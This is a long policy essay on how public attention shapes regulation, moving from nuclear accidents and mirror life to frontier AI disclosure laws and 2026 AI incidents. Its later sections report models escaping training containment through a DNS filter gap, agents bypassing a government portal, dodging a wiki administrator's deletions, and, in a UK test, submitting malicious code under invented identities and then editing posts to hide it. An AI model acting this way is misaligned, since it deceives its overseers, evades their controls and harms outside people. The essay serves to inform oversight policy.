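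Poberejsky and Gex reply that cancellations became much more drastic after the accident. Between 1980 and 1984, utilities abandoned 32 reactors that were already under construction, compared with three before the accident. This is a fair point, but overcapacity and interest rates were also at their worst in those years. The comparison with other countries has the same weakness, because it attributes to the accident everything that went wrong only in the United States. Some of the results are also hard to believe. Poberejsky and Gex suggest that without the accident, reactors would have been about three times as powerful and the American grid nearly five times as large.

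Researchers also disagree about how much regulation added to the cost of each plant. Koomey and Hultman accept that new rules after the accident made plants already under construction slower and more expensive to finish. But costs were already rising quickly, and builders had often started work with as little as 10% of the design finished. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. Some of the extra expense may have been the cost of making reactors safe, which the industry had not been paying before.

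Public opposition probably did add to the cost of building nuclear plants. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants did not. If higher wages or land prices were the reason, coal plants should have cost more there too. The finding is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that opponents caused costly delays. The opposition may also have had a harmful side effect, since many environmentalists of the time preferred coal to nuclear power, and coal plants killed far more people.

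### Chernobyl and the missing reactors

The Soviet Union had concealed the earlier accident at Leningrad, but it could not hide Chernobyl for long after radiation reached Sweden in April 1986. Engineers then modified every reactor of the same type, including its shutdown system, which had failed at Chernobyl. Governments also agreed to tell one another about accidents that might send radiation across a border. Soviet specialists could have modified the reactors years earlier, but it took worldwide attention to bring about both changes.

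In Finland, the share of people with a positive opinion of nuclear power fell from 35% to 22%. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, which led the government to close the existing plants and ban new ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) tried to measure Chernobyl's effect worldwide by comparing the yearly growth in the number of operating reactors before and after the accident in 34 countries that had ever had a reactor. The average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year after the accident. Multiplying this by 34 countries and 38 years gives a shortfall of 389 reactors, more than the 363 that those countries had in 1985.

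Makarin and colleagues used satellite measurements of haze to estimate the effect on health. They found that air in the nearest city became cleaner after a nuclear plant opened, and calculated that each plant saves about 816,000 years of life. By that estimate, the reactors that were never built would have saved about 318 million years of life. The researchers call the paper preliminary and warn readers not to take the figure literally.

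The warning is justified, because the figure of 389 assumes that reactor numbers would have kept growing at their average rate before 1986. In the United States that was very unlikely even before Chernobyl, since utilities had not ordered a reactor since 1978. Makarin and colleagues still attribute 173 unbuilt American reactors to Chernobyl, while Poberejsky and Gex attribute about 200 to Three Mile Island. These must be largely the same reactors, and some of them would not have been built even without the accidents.

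The result also depends heavily on the statistical method. When the researchers adjusted for national income, the yearly decline rose from 0.301 to 0.683 reactors per country, which would imply about 880 missing reactors instead of 389. The estimate also counts missing reactors but measures the health benefit per plant, and many plants have several reactors. If the average plant had two, the estimated loss would halve.

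Their evidence on politics is better than their worldwide total. In the United States, donations from fossil fuel companies became associated with votes against nuclear power only after Chernobyl, even when the researchers compared the same member of Congress at different times. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more speeches against nuclear power from 1987, while those sponsored by other unions did not. The miners' union group did not talk more about health in general.

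This complicates Culpepper's finding that business loses power when the public pays attention. Nuclear companies lost power, but their competitors gained some by using existing fear. After an AI accident, a developer's rivals or industries that AI threatens could do the same, and the rules they asked for might have little to do with what went wrong.

### Germany's phase-out

Germany provides a clearer case of public alarm leading to deaths, because the policy changed suddenly and for political reasons. In 2000 its government had agreed to close all nuclear plants by about 2022, but Angela Merkel's government later extended their lives into the 2030s. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, about 250,000 Germans joined protests. The government reversed itself within months, closing eight of the country's 17 reactors at once and scheduling the rest to close by 2022. (The last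 three ran until April 2023.)

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated how much each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They used a machine learning model trained on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants. The phase-out cut nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of this, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest.

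Jarvis and colleagues used the emissions of the plants that ran more to estimate about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. They put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for the deaths. Using a second method, based on pollution monitors near the plants, they valued the deaths at $4.3 billion, which is about 540 deaths a year at the value they placed on each life. But this method counted only people within 20 kilometres of a plant, so it probably missed many deaths. The published version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gives a lower range for the total cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

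Closing reactors also reduced the chance of a nuclear disaster, so Jarvis and colleagues asked how likely a disaster would have to be for the policy to break even. If the phase-out brought closures forward by about ten years, it would cost about $250 billion in total. An accident as bad as Fukushima might cost $750 billion. The policy would therefore break even only if, without the phase-out, the chance of such an accident in Germany over 21 years was at least about one in three.

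The real chance was much smaller. The researchers cite an estimate that the world has a 50% chance of an accident on that scale every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its chance of such an accident over 21 years comes to 1% at most. Justifying even the lowest cost in the published version would require a chance of nearly 10%. Still, 81% of German residents supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey, according to emLab's *Out of phase*.

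The deaths came from closing nuclear plants before coal plants, and a government could have responded to the same protests by closing coal plants faster. Delucchi, an outside researcher, told Grist that everyone already knew coal did more harm than nuclear power, and that the more important question was how much nuclear energy the world should have in the long term. Still, the German case is good evidence for Sunstein's argument that precautions create their own hazards and that people overlook the less vivid ones, such as deaths from coal plants, whose individual victims nobody can identify.

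Slower construction may also have made the remaining reactors more dangerous. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, democracies ran older reactors than other countries did, and older reactors have more accidents. New designs also have far lower calculated rates of serious core accidents. A rule that blocks new AI models could similarly keep people using older ones that are easier to misuse. But developers replace models much faster than utilities replace reactors, and a newer model is often more dangerous because it can do more.

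Whether the reaction to nuclear accidents was a mistake depends on the size of the danger. The German calculation comes out against the phase-out because an accident was unlikely and its cost, though huge, was limited. The same method would favour stopping a technology with a several per cent chance of killing most people, even if stopping it cost far more than $12 billion a year.

### Mirror life

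Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses only one form for its proteins and one for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy it. The viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not infect it. If the bacterium could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

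In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), 38 scientists warned in December 2024 against making a mirror bacterium. Some of them had spent years working towards making one, as two of the group explained in Think Global Health. They thought scientists might be able to do it in 10 to 30 years. According to The New York Times (2024), they called for a ban on research that could lead to a mirror bacterium and supported the warning with a 299-page technical report.

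Adamala and colleagues wanted a broad discussion of what to do next, which a private agreement could not have provided. Laboratories in several countries were developing mirror-image molecules for good reasons, such as making drugs that the body breaks down slowly. If 38 people had privately agreed to stop, other researchers could have continued without knowing of any danger. The essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* argues that the threat is avoidable only if everybody knows about it. Publicity might also give a malicious group the idea of making mirror organisms, but that idea was already old and no group could act on it for many years.

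Publicity was much safer because the scientists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone could create them. The early warning also meant that few people had much to lose. No company was selling mirror bacteria, and researchers could keep making mirror-image molecules while agreeing not to assemble a living cell. By contrast, AI developers who warn about their next model expect to sell it, and no equally clear line separates a safe model from a dangerous one.

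Researchers later held meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to examine the warning and discuss where to set limits. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms, but such recommendations don't bind laboratories. In late 2026 it was too early to judge whether the warning had worked, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by then even without it.

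Mirror life also never became as important to voters as the cost of living. Newspapers covered the warning, but it worked mainly by reaching scientists and their funders. The case is therefore better evidence that early disclosure helps than that high public attention does.

### What comparisons between loud and quiet cases can show

Danger attracts public attention, and people began watching nuclear power more closely after accidents. Comparing the number of disasters among technologies the public watched with the number among those it ignored would therefore make attention look harmful, even if it prevented further accidents.

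How a case ended also affects whether and how people remember it. If recombinant bacteria had caused an epidemic in 1980, historians might describe Asilomar as scientists giving themselves permission to continue their research. The Cambridge board is famous partly because it behaved sensibly. Several other American towns debated the same research, but few people now remember what they decided.

Secret programmes look safer than they are because outsiders don't hear about their near-misses. Suppose a public industry has 10 near-misses and reports nine, while a secret programme has 50 and historians eventually discover five. The secret programme would appear safer, although it had five times as many near-misses. The Leningrad accident became widely known only because a worse one followed and the Soviet Union then collapsed, and nobody knows how many similar accidents are still secret.

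Finally, the cases differ in much more than public attention. Nuclear plants take years to build and stand in one place, while a biologist can change an experiment in a week. There are too few cases to separate the effect of attention from these other differences, so historians can't use them to tell how often attention helps.

A single well-documented case can still refute a general claim. The Cambridge case shows that ordinary people can handle a technical risk, and the German case shows that an attentive public does not always focus on whatever kills the most people. The NIH relaxed its guidelines, which shows that rules adopted because of public alarm can loosen when the evidence changes.

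The cases also differ in how easily people could undo an excessive response. The NIH could relax its guidelines by revising a document, but German utilities could not easily reopen a reactor after dismantling it and losing its staff. Governments that respond to alarm about AI will often be unsure how large the danger is, so they have good reason to prefer measures they can later tighten or relax. That preference would be a mistake, however, if waiting for better evidence might allow an irreversible catastrophe.

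## What frontier AI developers disclose and who uses it

Governments need evidence to decide when to tighten or relax a rule, and most evidence about frontier AI starts out inside the companies that build it. By late 2026, California and the European Union required developers to share some of this evidence, and New York was about to do the same.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has nearly identical provisions. The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice sets out what companies that sign it must do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares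 these laws section by section, and the table follows its interpretation.

| Document | Legal source | Recipient | Timing relative to internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | SB 53, RAISE Act | The public | Standing policy that must cover risks from internal use; the developer reviews it every year |
| Safety framework | EU code | Regulators | Standing policy for the model's whole life |
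| System card or similar report on a model | SB 53, RAISE Act | The public | Before release to outsiders, so possibly months after internal deployment begins |
| Detailed model report | EU code | Regulators | When the developer puts the model on the market |
| Incident report | SB 53 (within 15 days), RAISE Act (within 72 hours), EU code | Regulators | At any stage, but only after something has gone wrong |
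| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | SB 53, RAISE Act | Regulators, in confidence | Every three months, during internal deployment |

The public can read developers' general policies and their reports on released models, but most of what developers must disclose about particular unreleased models goes to officials. Even EU regulators learn little about a model that a company never releases, because they mainly get the company's framework, a high-level description of its procedures.

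SB 53 also requires developers to report only some incidents. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Most of the known incidents of 2026 hurt nobody, and several happened during tests, so developers could probably have left many of them unreported to the Californian authorities without breaking this law.

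SB 53 makes a developer's own published framework enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This is a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing power, but the damage to their reputation from a court finding could hurt them more.

### What developers add voluntarily

One of OpenAI's two safety frameworks, the *Preparedness Framework*, is the company's own policy. If a model reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards are in place. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decision.

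In May 2026 OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). According to the framework, the older policy may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. An outsider who suspects OpenAI has broken a promise may therefore have to work out which document contains the promise before knowing whether the law applies.

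Developers sometimes publish a great deal about models that the public cannot use. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for public release but still issued a system card of 244 pages. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* picked out its apparently contradictory conclusions that this was Anthropic's best-aligned model and probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. (A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.)

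Other voluntary disclosures contain much less. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes a form in which developers describe their own practices. One developer answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. The answer puts the company on record but doesn't show which incidents the company studied or what it did about them.

### Three gaps in the coverage of internal deployment

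Kwon and Casper found that all the laws they studied, and a bill in the US Congress, could leave internal deployment with too little oversight.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that term. It could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A developer could describe months of real work as an experiment. The RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

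Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act would cover most internal models in serious use, but nobody has tested this reading. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment. Its rules for general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market, but an explanatory passage treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An exemption for scientific research probably does not cover a model that speeds up commercial development.

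An assessment of an internal model can go out of date because the company can change the model every day, whereas it releases products in distinct versions. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do much more, although the company judged each change too small to report. Under the American state laws, the company itself sets the criteria for a substantial change. The EU code lists possible triggers, such as access to additional tools, but still leaves the company to judge whether they undermine its case for safety.

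The quarterly summaries reduce this problem but don't solve it. Kokotajlo guessed that developers kept a new capability to themselves for three to nine months. A model kept back for only three months might appear in just one summary before its release, and officials could receive that summary after the model had already been in use for weeks.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries from developers but let them withhold the underlying test results, methods and logs. Neither law gives regulators a way to independently verify what companies tell them. The congressional bill would let officials demand code, training data and the models themselves, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. The RAISE Act helps a little by requiring large developers to register every two years, but registration does not reveal which models they use internally.

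Employees could fill some of this gap. SB 53 requires an anonymous channel for reporting concerns and monthly updates on what the company has done about them. But it protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who noticed a danger while working on something else might not qualify. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

These findings come from reading legal texts in January 2026, before regulators had much experience applying them, so they identify ways companies could avoid oversight, not cases where companies did. Kwon and Casper also overstate one point when they write that internal deployment gives outsiders no signals at all. In the following months, several models that were unreleased or being tested attacked or contacted outside systems, and the owners of those systems noticed. Those signals existed only because containment had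 failed. As developers get better at cutting their models off from the internet, outsiders will see fewer accidents for themselves and depend more on what companies tell them.

Kwon and Casper list several remedies, each with a drawback. Duties could begin when a company relies on a model for important work, though officials would struggle to verify that. They could instead begin when running the model takes a set amount of computing power, which is easier to measure but tracks danger less closely. Regulators could also demand continuous logs and raw test results. Nuclear inspectors already work inside power stations, and drug companies submit trial plans before testing begins, so trade secrets and technical difficulty don't have to rule out close inspection.

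### Ratings for people who don't read the documents

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies' disclosures on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, the average company scored about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall came from new indicators and newly added companies, so it doesn't mean every developer became more secretive.

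The index measures openness, so a company could score well by candidly describing a dangerous model. The AI Safety Index is meant to measure safety itself. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their published policies, conduct and answers to a questionnaire. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind received a C. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people.

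Both ratings depend largely on what companies choose to reveal, and the transparency index assesses models that customers can already use. The ratings let a busy legislator or investor see that one developer publishes less than another, but a good score is weak evidence about an unreleased model.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On September 16, OpenAI promised to disclose more about its models' misbehaviour. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* described how the company would investigate and publish such cases, and came with six reports from the previous six months. OpenAI was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Four days later, another incident occurred, involving an unreleased OpenAI model.

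The model was training on a research task with a stored copy of the web and should have had no access to the live internet. On September 20 it found a gap in OpenAI's filter on the Domain Name System, the service that turns website names into network addresses, and used it to query an outside chatbot for help. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued until someone stopped it by hand two and a half hours later.

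OpenAI staff therefore knew about the escape the same day, and the public learned of it at the end of that week. On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed several other incidents, and within hours it announced a pause in training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. In the incident report, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring detected this one, but OpenAI had evidently given too little thought in the safety case to what would happen after detection.

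OpenAI later dated the pause from September 20 to October 1. The incident report suggests that the pause began with the affected run and that OpenAI stopped the other runs later, so some may have continued for several days with the same weakness.

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline training environments that the company had tested by having its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that should have been separate.

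In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for research, internal deployment and release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A halt that fast would have saved most of the two and a half hours in September, but not the minutes before anyone noticed. It also depends on a person or an automated system giving the order.

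OpenAI told the public about this incident within a week, faster than SB 53 would have required if the law had covered it. It had been much slower with other incidents. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, but OpenAI didn't notify the authorities until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

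OpenAI also waited weeks to disclose that its agents had taken over a German wiki. The site's administrator was already deleting their pages by June 19. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that one agent noticed the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". Outside researchers traced related traffic to OpenAI's network addresses. According to TechRadar, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. That was true, but OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to tell the wiki's owner that its agents were filling the site with messages.

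The faster disclosure in September may show that the new framework worked, but by then OpenAI was also under unusual pressure because the attack on Hugging Face had led to a Senate investigation. One prompt report under intense attention doesn't show how OpenAI would behave when it gets little attention.

### The British test in July 2026

The incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a useful comparison because a government body had to decide whether to publish its own mistake. AISI had told AI agents to find protected data in a simulated computer network. It gave them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks.

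| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| July 25–28 | Agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs | Maintainers of an open-source project saw suspicious code but not where it came from |
| July 28 | A security alert led AISI to stop the tests within an hour | AISI |
| By August 4 | AISI told GitHub, where the agents had posted code, and then published a report | The affected parties, then the public |
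| October 1 | AISI described changes to its security | The public |
| October 23 | AISI published an investigation of why the model had attacked | The public |

UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases people's vigilance had narrowly prevented it.

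OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions. OpenAI says that in one of them, the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. A single company's logs might not have revealed that connection, so the incident shows why it is useful for investigators to be able to compare several developers' models.

General security monitoring alerted AISI when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran. The software maintainer, an outsider, caught the harmful code but could not have known that a government test had produced it. Neither AISI nor the maintainer had enough evidence to explain the incident alone.

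Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the news on August 4, a week after the alert. By August 6, Representative Ted Lieu was citing the report as a reason to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Forkast. AISI also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

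At the time of the first report, AISI did not know how far Mythos 5 had believed it was in a fictional exercise. The follow-up investigation in October answered that question by replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might disappear outside a test. Anthropic, which had played down its own earlier incidents, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

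AISI changed its methods as a result. It now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access in these tests, and it has been adding monitors that can block an action during a test. The models show less sign of change. On September 28, AISI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI may have done much of Astra's training before August, so this is not strong evidence that OpenAI ignored the warning.

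The incident also shows how slowly published warnings can take effect. On July 21, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. The same day, OpenAI made a security disclosure that AISI later compared with its own incident. Forkast reports that Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23. On July 25, AISI's agents, which had open internet access, began attacking real targets. The relevant experts had written the warnings or could easily have read them, but AISI conceded that it had not revisited its old judgment about internet access quickly enough.

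### Whether disclosure works with few readers

Most people will never read a system card, so its effect depends on a small number of specialists, whose work is often useful. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology drew attention to an overlooked detail, a new 24-hour review of a model's alignment before wider internal use by agents. The review is one of the few published facts about how a developer decides when to begin internal deployment. The newsletter thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment and explaining why, but argued that monitoring would not fix a model that circumvents its instructions whenever it can.

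A few readers have also caught companies breaking written commitments. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and xAI published a framework in August. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a system card, although it had promised governments to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. Researchers and journalists complained, and Google published a short system card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its commitment. Google denied doing so.

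In both cases a handful of people got results without making AI a leading issue for voters, but they obtained only a late document. Anyone can see that a promised report is missing, but only someone with access to the company can see that it skipped a test or left a monitor switched off. Developers therefore have more reason to keep promises about publishing than promises about what they do in private.

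Outsiders discovered more serious problems from traces that models left on other people's computers. System cards would not have led readers to the German wiki case or to a second one, in which the research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. According to TechSpot, OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence of damage.

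Outsiders can check a company's account more easily when they have access to its records. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shared more data with them than it had published. METR (2026) wrote that this greatly strengthened the report's scientific value. OpenAI could have refused, and a law that required only summaries would not have given the investigators this data.

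It is harder to show that disclosure made a developer safer. OpenAI would probably have repaired its failed shutdown even if the public hadn't known, because it wants to control its own models. Public promises may still have led to a better repair, since OpenAI had to explain in October and November how the new system worked. The clearest evidence would be a change that cost a developer money and that it didn't want to make. Fulfilling a promise after missing the deadline doesn't meet that standard, but a two-week pause after a security failure comes closer.

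### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Disclosing everything would sometimes cause the harm that disclosure is meant to prevent. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about recent advances in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and government secrets. The companies had found weaknesses and told the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

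The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency, which protects American government communications and intercepts foreign ones, wanted both companies to pause this research. It also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

There is a much stronger case for withholding these results than for hiding a model's misbehaviour. Criminals can do little with a report that a model deceived its developer, but a detailed method for breaking a cipher could be all they need for an attack. Defenders may also need years to replace the cipher in every phone, bank and power station that relies on it, and anyone who has recorded messages encrypted with it could read them later.

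Keeping a weakness secret protects people only until someone else finds it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If a rival government's models are months behind, secrecy may give defenders little more than those months. That time helps only if the people who maintain the vulnerable systems learn enough to start replacing them.

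Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw usually tell the maker privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, which gives the maker time and a reason to fix it. A weakness in a widely used cipher might need far longer, but AI developers could tell people which systems to stop using before explaining how to break them. Independent cryptographers could check the results in confidence, much as METR checks Anthropic's risk reports, and tell the public whether the claim that there is no immediate threat is sound.

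The US government is a poor choice as the only outside recipient of a method for secretly reading other people's messages, because an agency that intercepts communications can benefit when nobody repairs the weakness. A small group with the method would also have an advantage over rivals, judges and journalists, which is the kind of power voters most need to know about. Developers could keep the method secret and still publish who has access to it, what those people may use it for and when an outside body will review the restriction.

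## AI rules made with and without public attention

Between 2023 and 2026, legislators and officials made several important decisions about frontier AI, some after heated arguments and others in private. If public attention makes rules clumsy, as Leicht argues, the decisions voters noticed should be less suited to catastrophic risk than the ones they ignored. Testing this requires evidence of how much public attention each decision received, because people involved in a fierce argument among specialists can mistake it for public interest.

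The most useful evidence about public attention to the earlier decisions is Trippenbach and colleagues' search data, in which "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025. By then the EU had passed its AI Act, California's governor had vetoed a safety bill, and the US Senate had voted on whether to stop states from regulating AI. Search data usually show levels relative to a later peak, so "near zero" doesn't mean that nobody searched, and English search terms are weak evidence about French or German voters. In 2026, Pew polled in July (under 4% named AI) and AP-NORC in October (35%), but their questions differ too much to show how much attention grew in between.

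### California's two bills

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. It would have banned a developer from releasing such a model, or using it for anything except training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would help cause mass casualties or comparable harm.

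OpenAI, Google, Meta and many technology investors opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk, several leading AI scientists and more than a hundred people from the film industry supported it. The legislature passed it by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security about smaller models.

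The fight over the bill was loud, but mostly among people with a professional interest in AI. Each side commissioned polls, and the results depended heavily on how the question described the bill, which suggests that few voters had a firm opinion. Newsom therefore risked little with voters whichever way he decided. This looks more like Culpepper's quiet politics than a case of public alarm distorting a law.

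Newsom then asked three academics to advise him, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. They published a draft report in March 2025, took comments, and finished it in June. In the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill. They recommended that developers disclose more, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, that companies report harmful incidents, and that officials be able to change the thresholds for which models a rule covers. They also argued that governments should act on forecasts, simulations and history as well as on harms that have already happened. A government that acted only on past harms could not make rules to prevent catastrophes until after the first one.

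Bommasani and colleagues left out jobs and the environmental effects of data centres, which were among the AI issues that later worried voters most. Leicht recommends this kind of narrow, expert discussion. Wiener used the group's advice to expand another bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A model with an unreasonable risk | Ban on release and on practical use inside the company | No ban, but the developer must follow its own published framework |
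| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Staff who report dangers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection mainly for staff who work on critical risks |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first violation that caused serious harm | $1 million per violation |

California therefore gave up the power to stop a dangerous model, including one deployed internally, and the outside check on developers' claims. In return it got a law that was in force, that large developers could accept, and that New York soon copied in most respects. The Carnegie Endowment attributes state bills' wider shift from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Newsom's complaint about judging models by size had little effect on the outcome, since SB 53 uses the same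 computing threshold and adds a revenue test.

Expert advice made compromise possible, as Leicht would expect, but the resulting law, SB 53, was much weaker than the bill that had failed. The experts aren't solely to blame, because they had recommended third-party evaluation, which SB 53 doesn't require.

Public interest in AI regulation rose a month before Newsom signed SB 53, after the press reported on Adam Raine's suicide. California responded with a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53. The concern about chatbots didn't derail SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, though Leicht might have feared it would. It also didn't strengthen SB 53, which counts against Trippenbach and colleagues' hope that concern about children would create demand for rules on larger dangers.

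### The Senate vote on state laws

SB 53 might have had little effect if Congress had stopped states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Senate rules restrict what a budget bill can contain, so the Commerce Committee required states to comply with the moratorium to receive federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

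The vote count exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, had negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect children online and musicians in her state. After she withdrew from the compromise, the moratorium's supporters could see they had lost, and Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. State officials from both parties had also campaigned against losing their powers. Leicht cites this coalition as able to block a law but not to write one.

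The coalition was broad, but searches for AI regulation were still low, so its strength came from organised groups rather than ordinary voters. Many of these groups were not thinking about catastrophe, but they protected the power that California used three months later to pass SB 53. A coalition that only blocks proposals can therefore reduce catastrophic risk without understanding it, if it blocks the right ones. That power came under threat again in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

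### ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act regulated AI mainly by use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring and policing. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they have no single use. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made such models famous. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes how the EU scrambled to change the Act to cover them. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed specific duties for their developers.

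The EU's member governments had already been working for months on a text that mentioned general-purpose AI when ChatGPT was released. They adopted the text six days later, but it left the Commission to settle most of the details. Late in 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The final deal kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added stricter ones for the most capable.

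Public attention probably improved this law, since the original version would have missed much of what makes frontier AI dangerous. But ChatGPT also gave legislators direct experience of a general-purpose model, so they could see that one system could write code, give medical advice and draft propaganda. A private demonstration might have shown them the same thing, but it would have given them less reason to resist three large governments.

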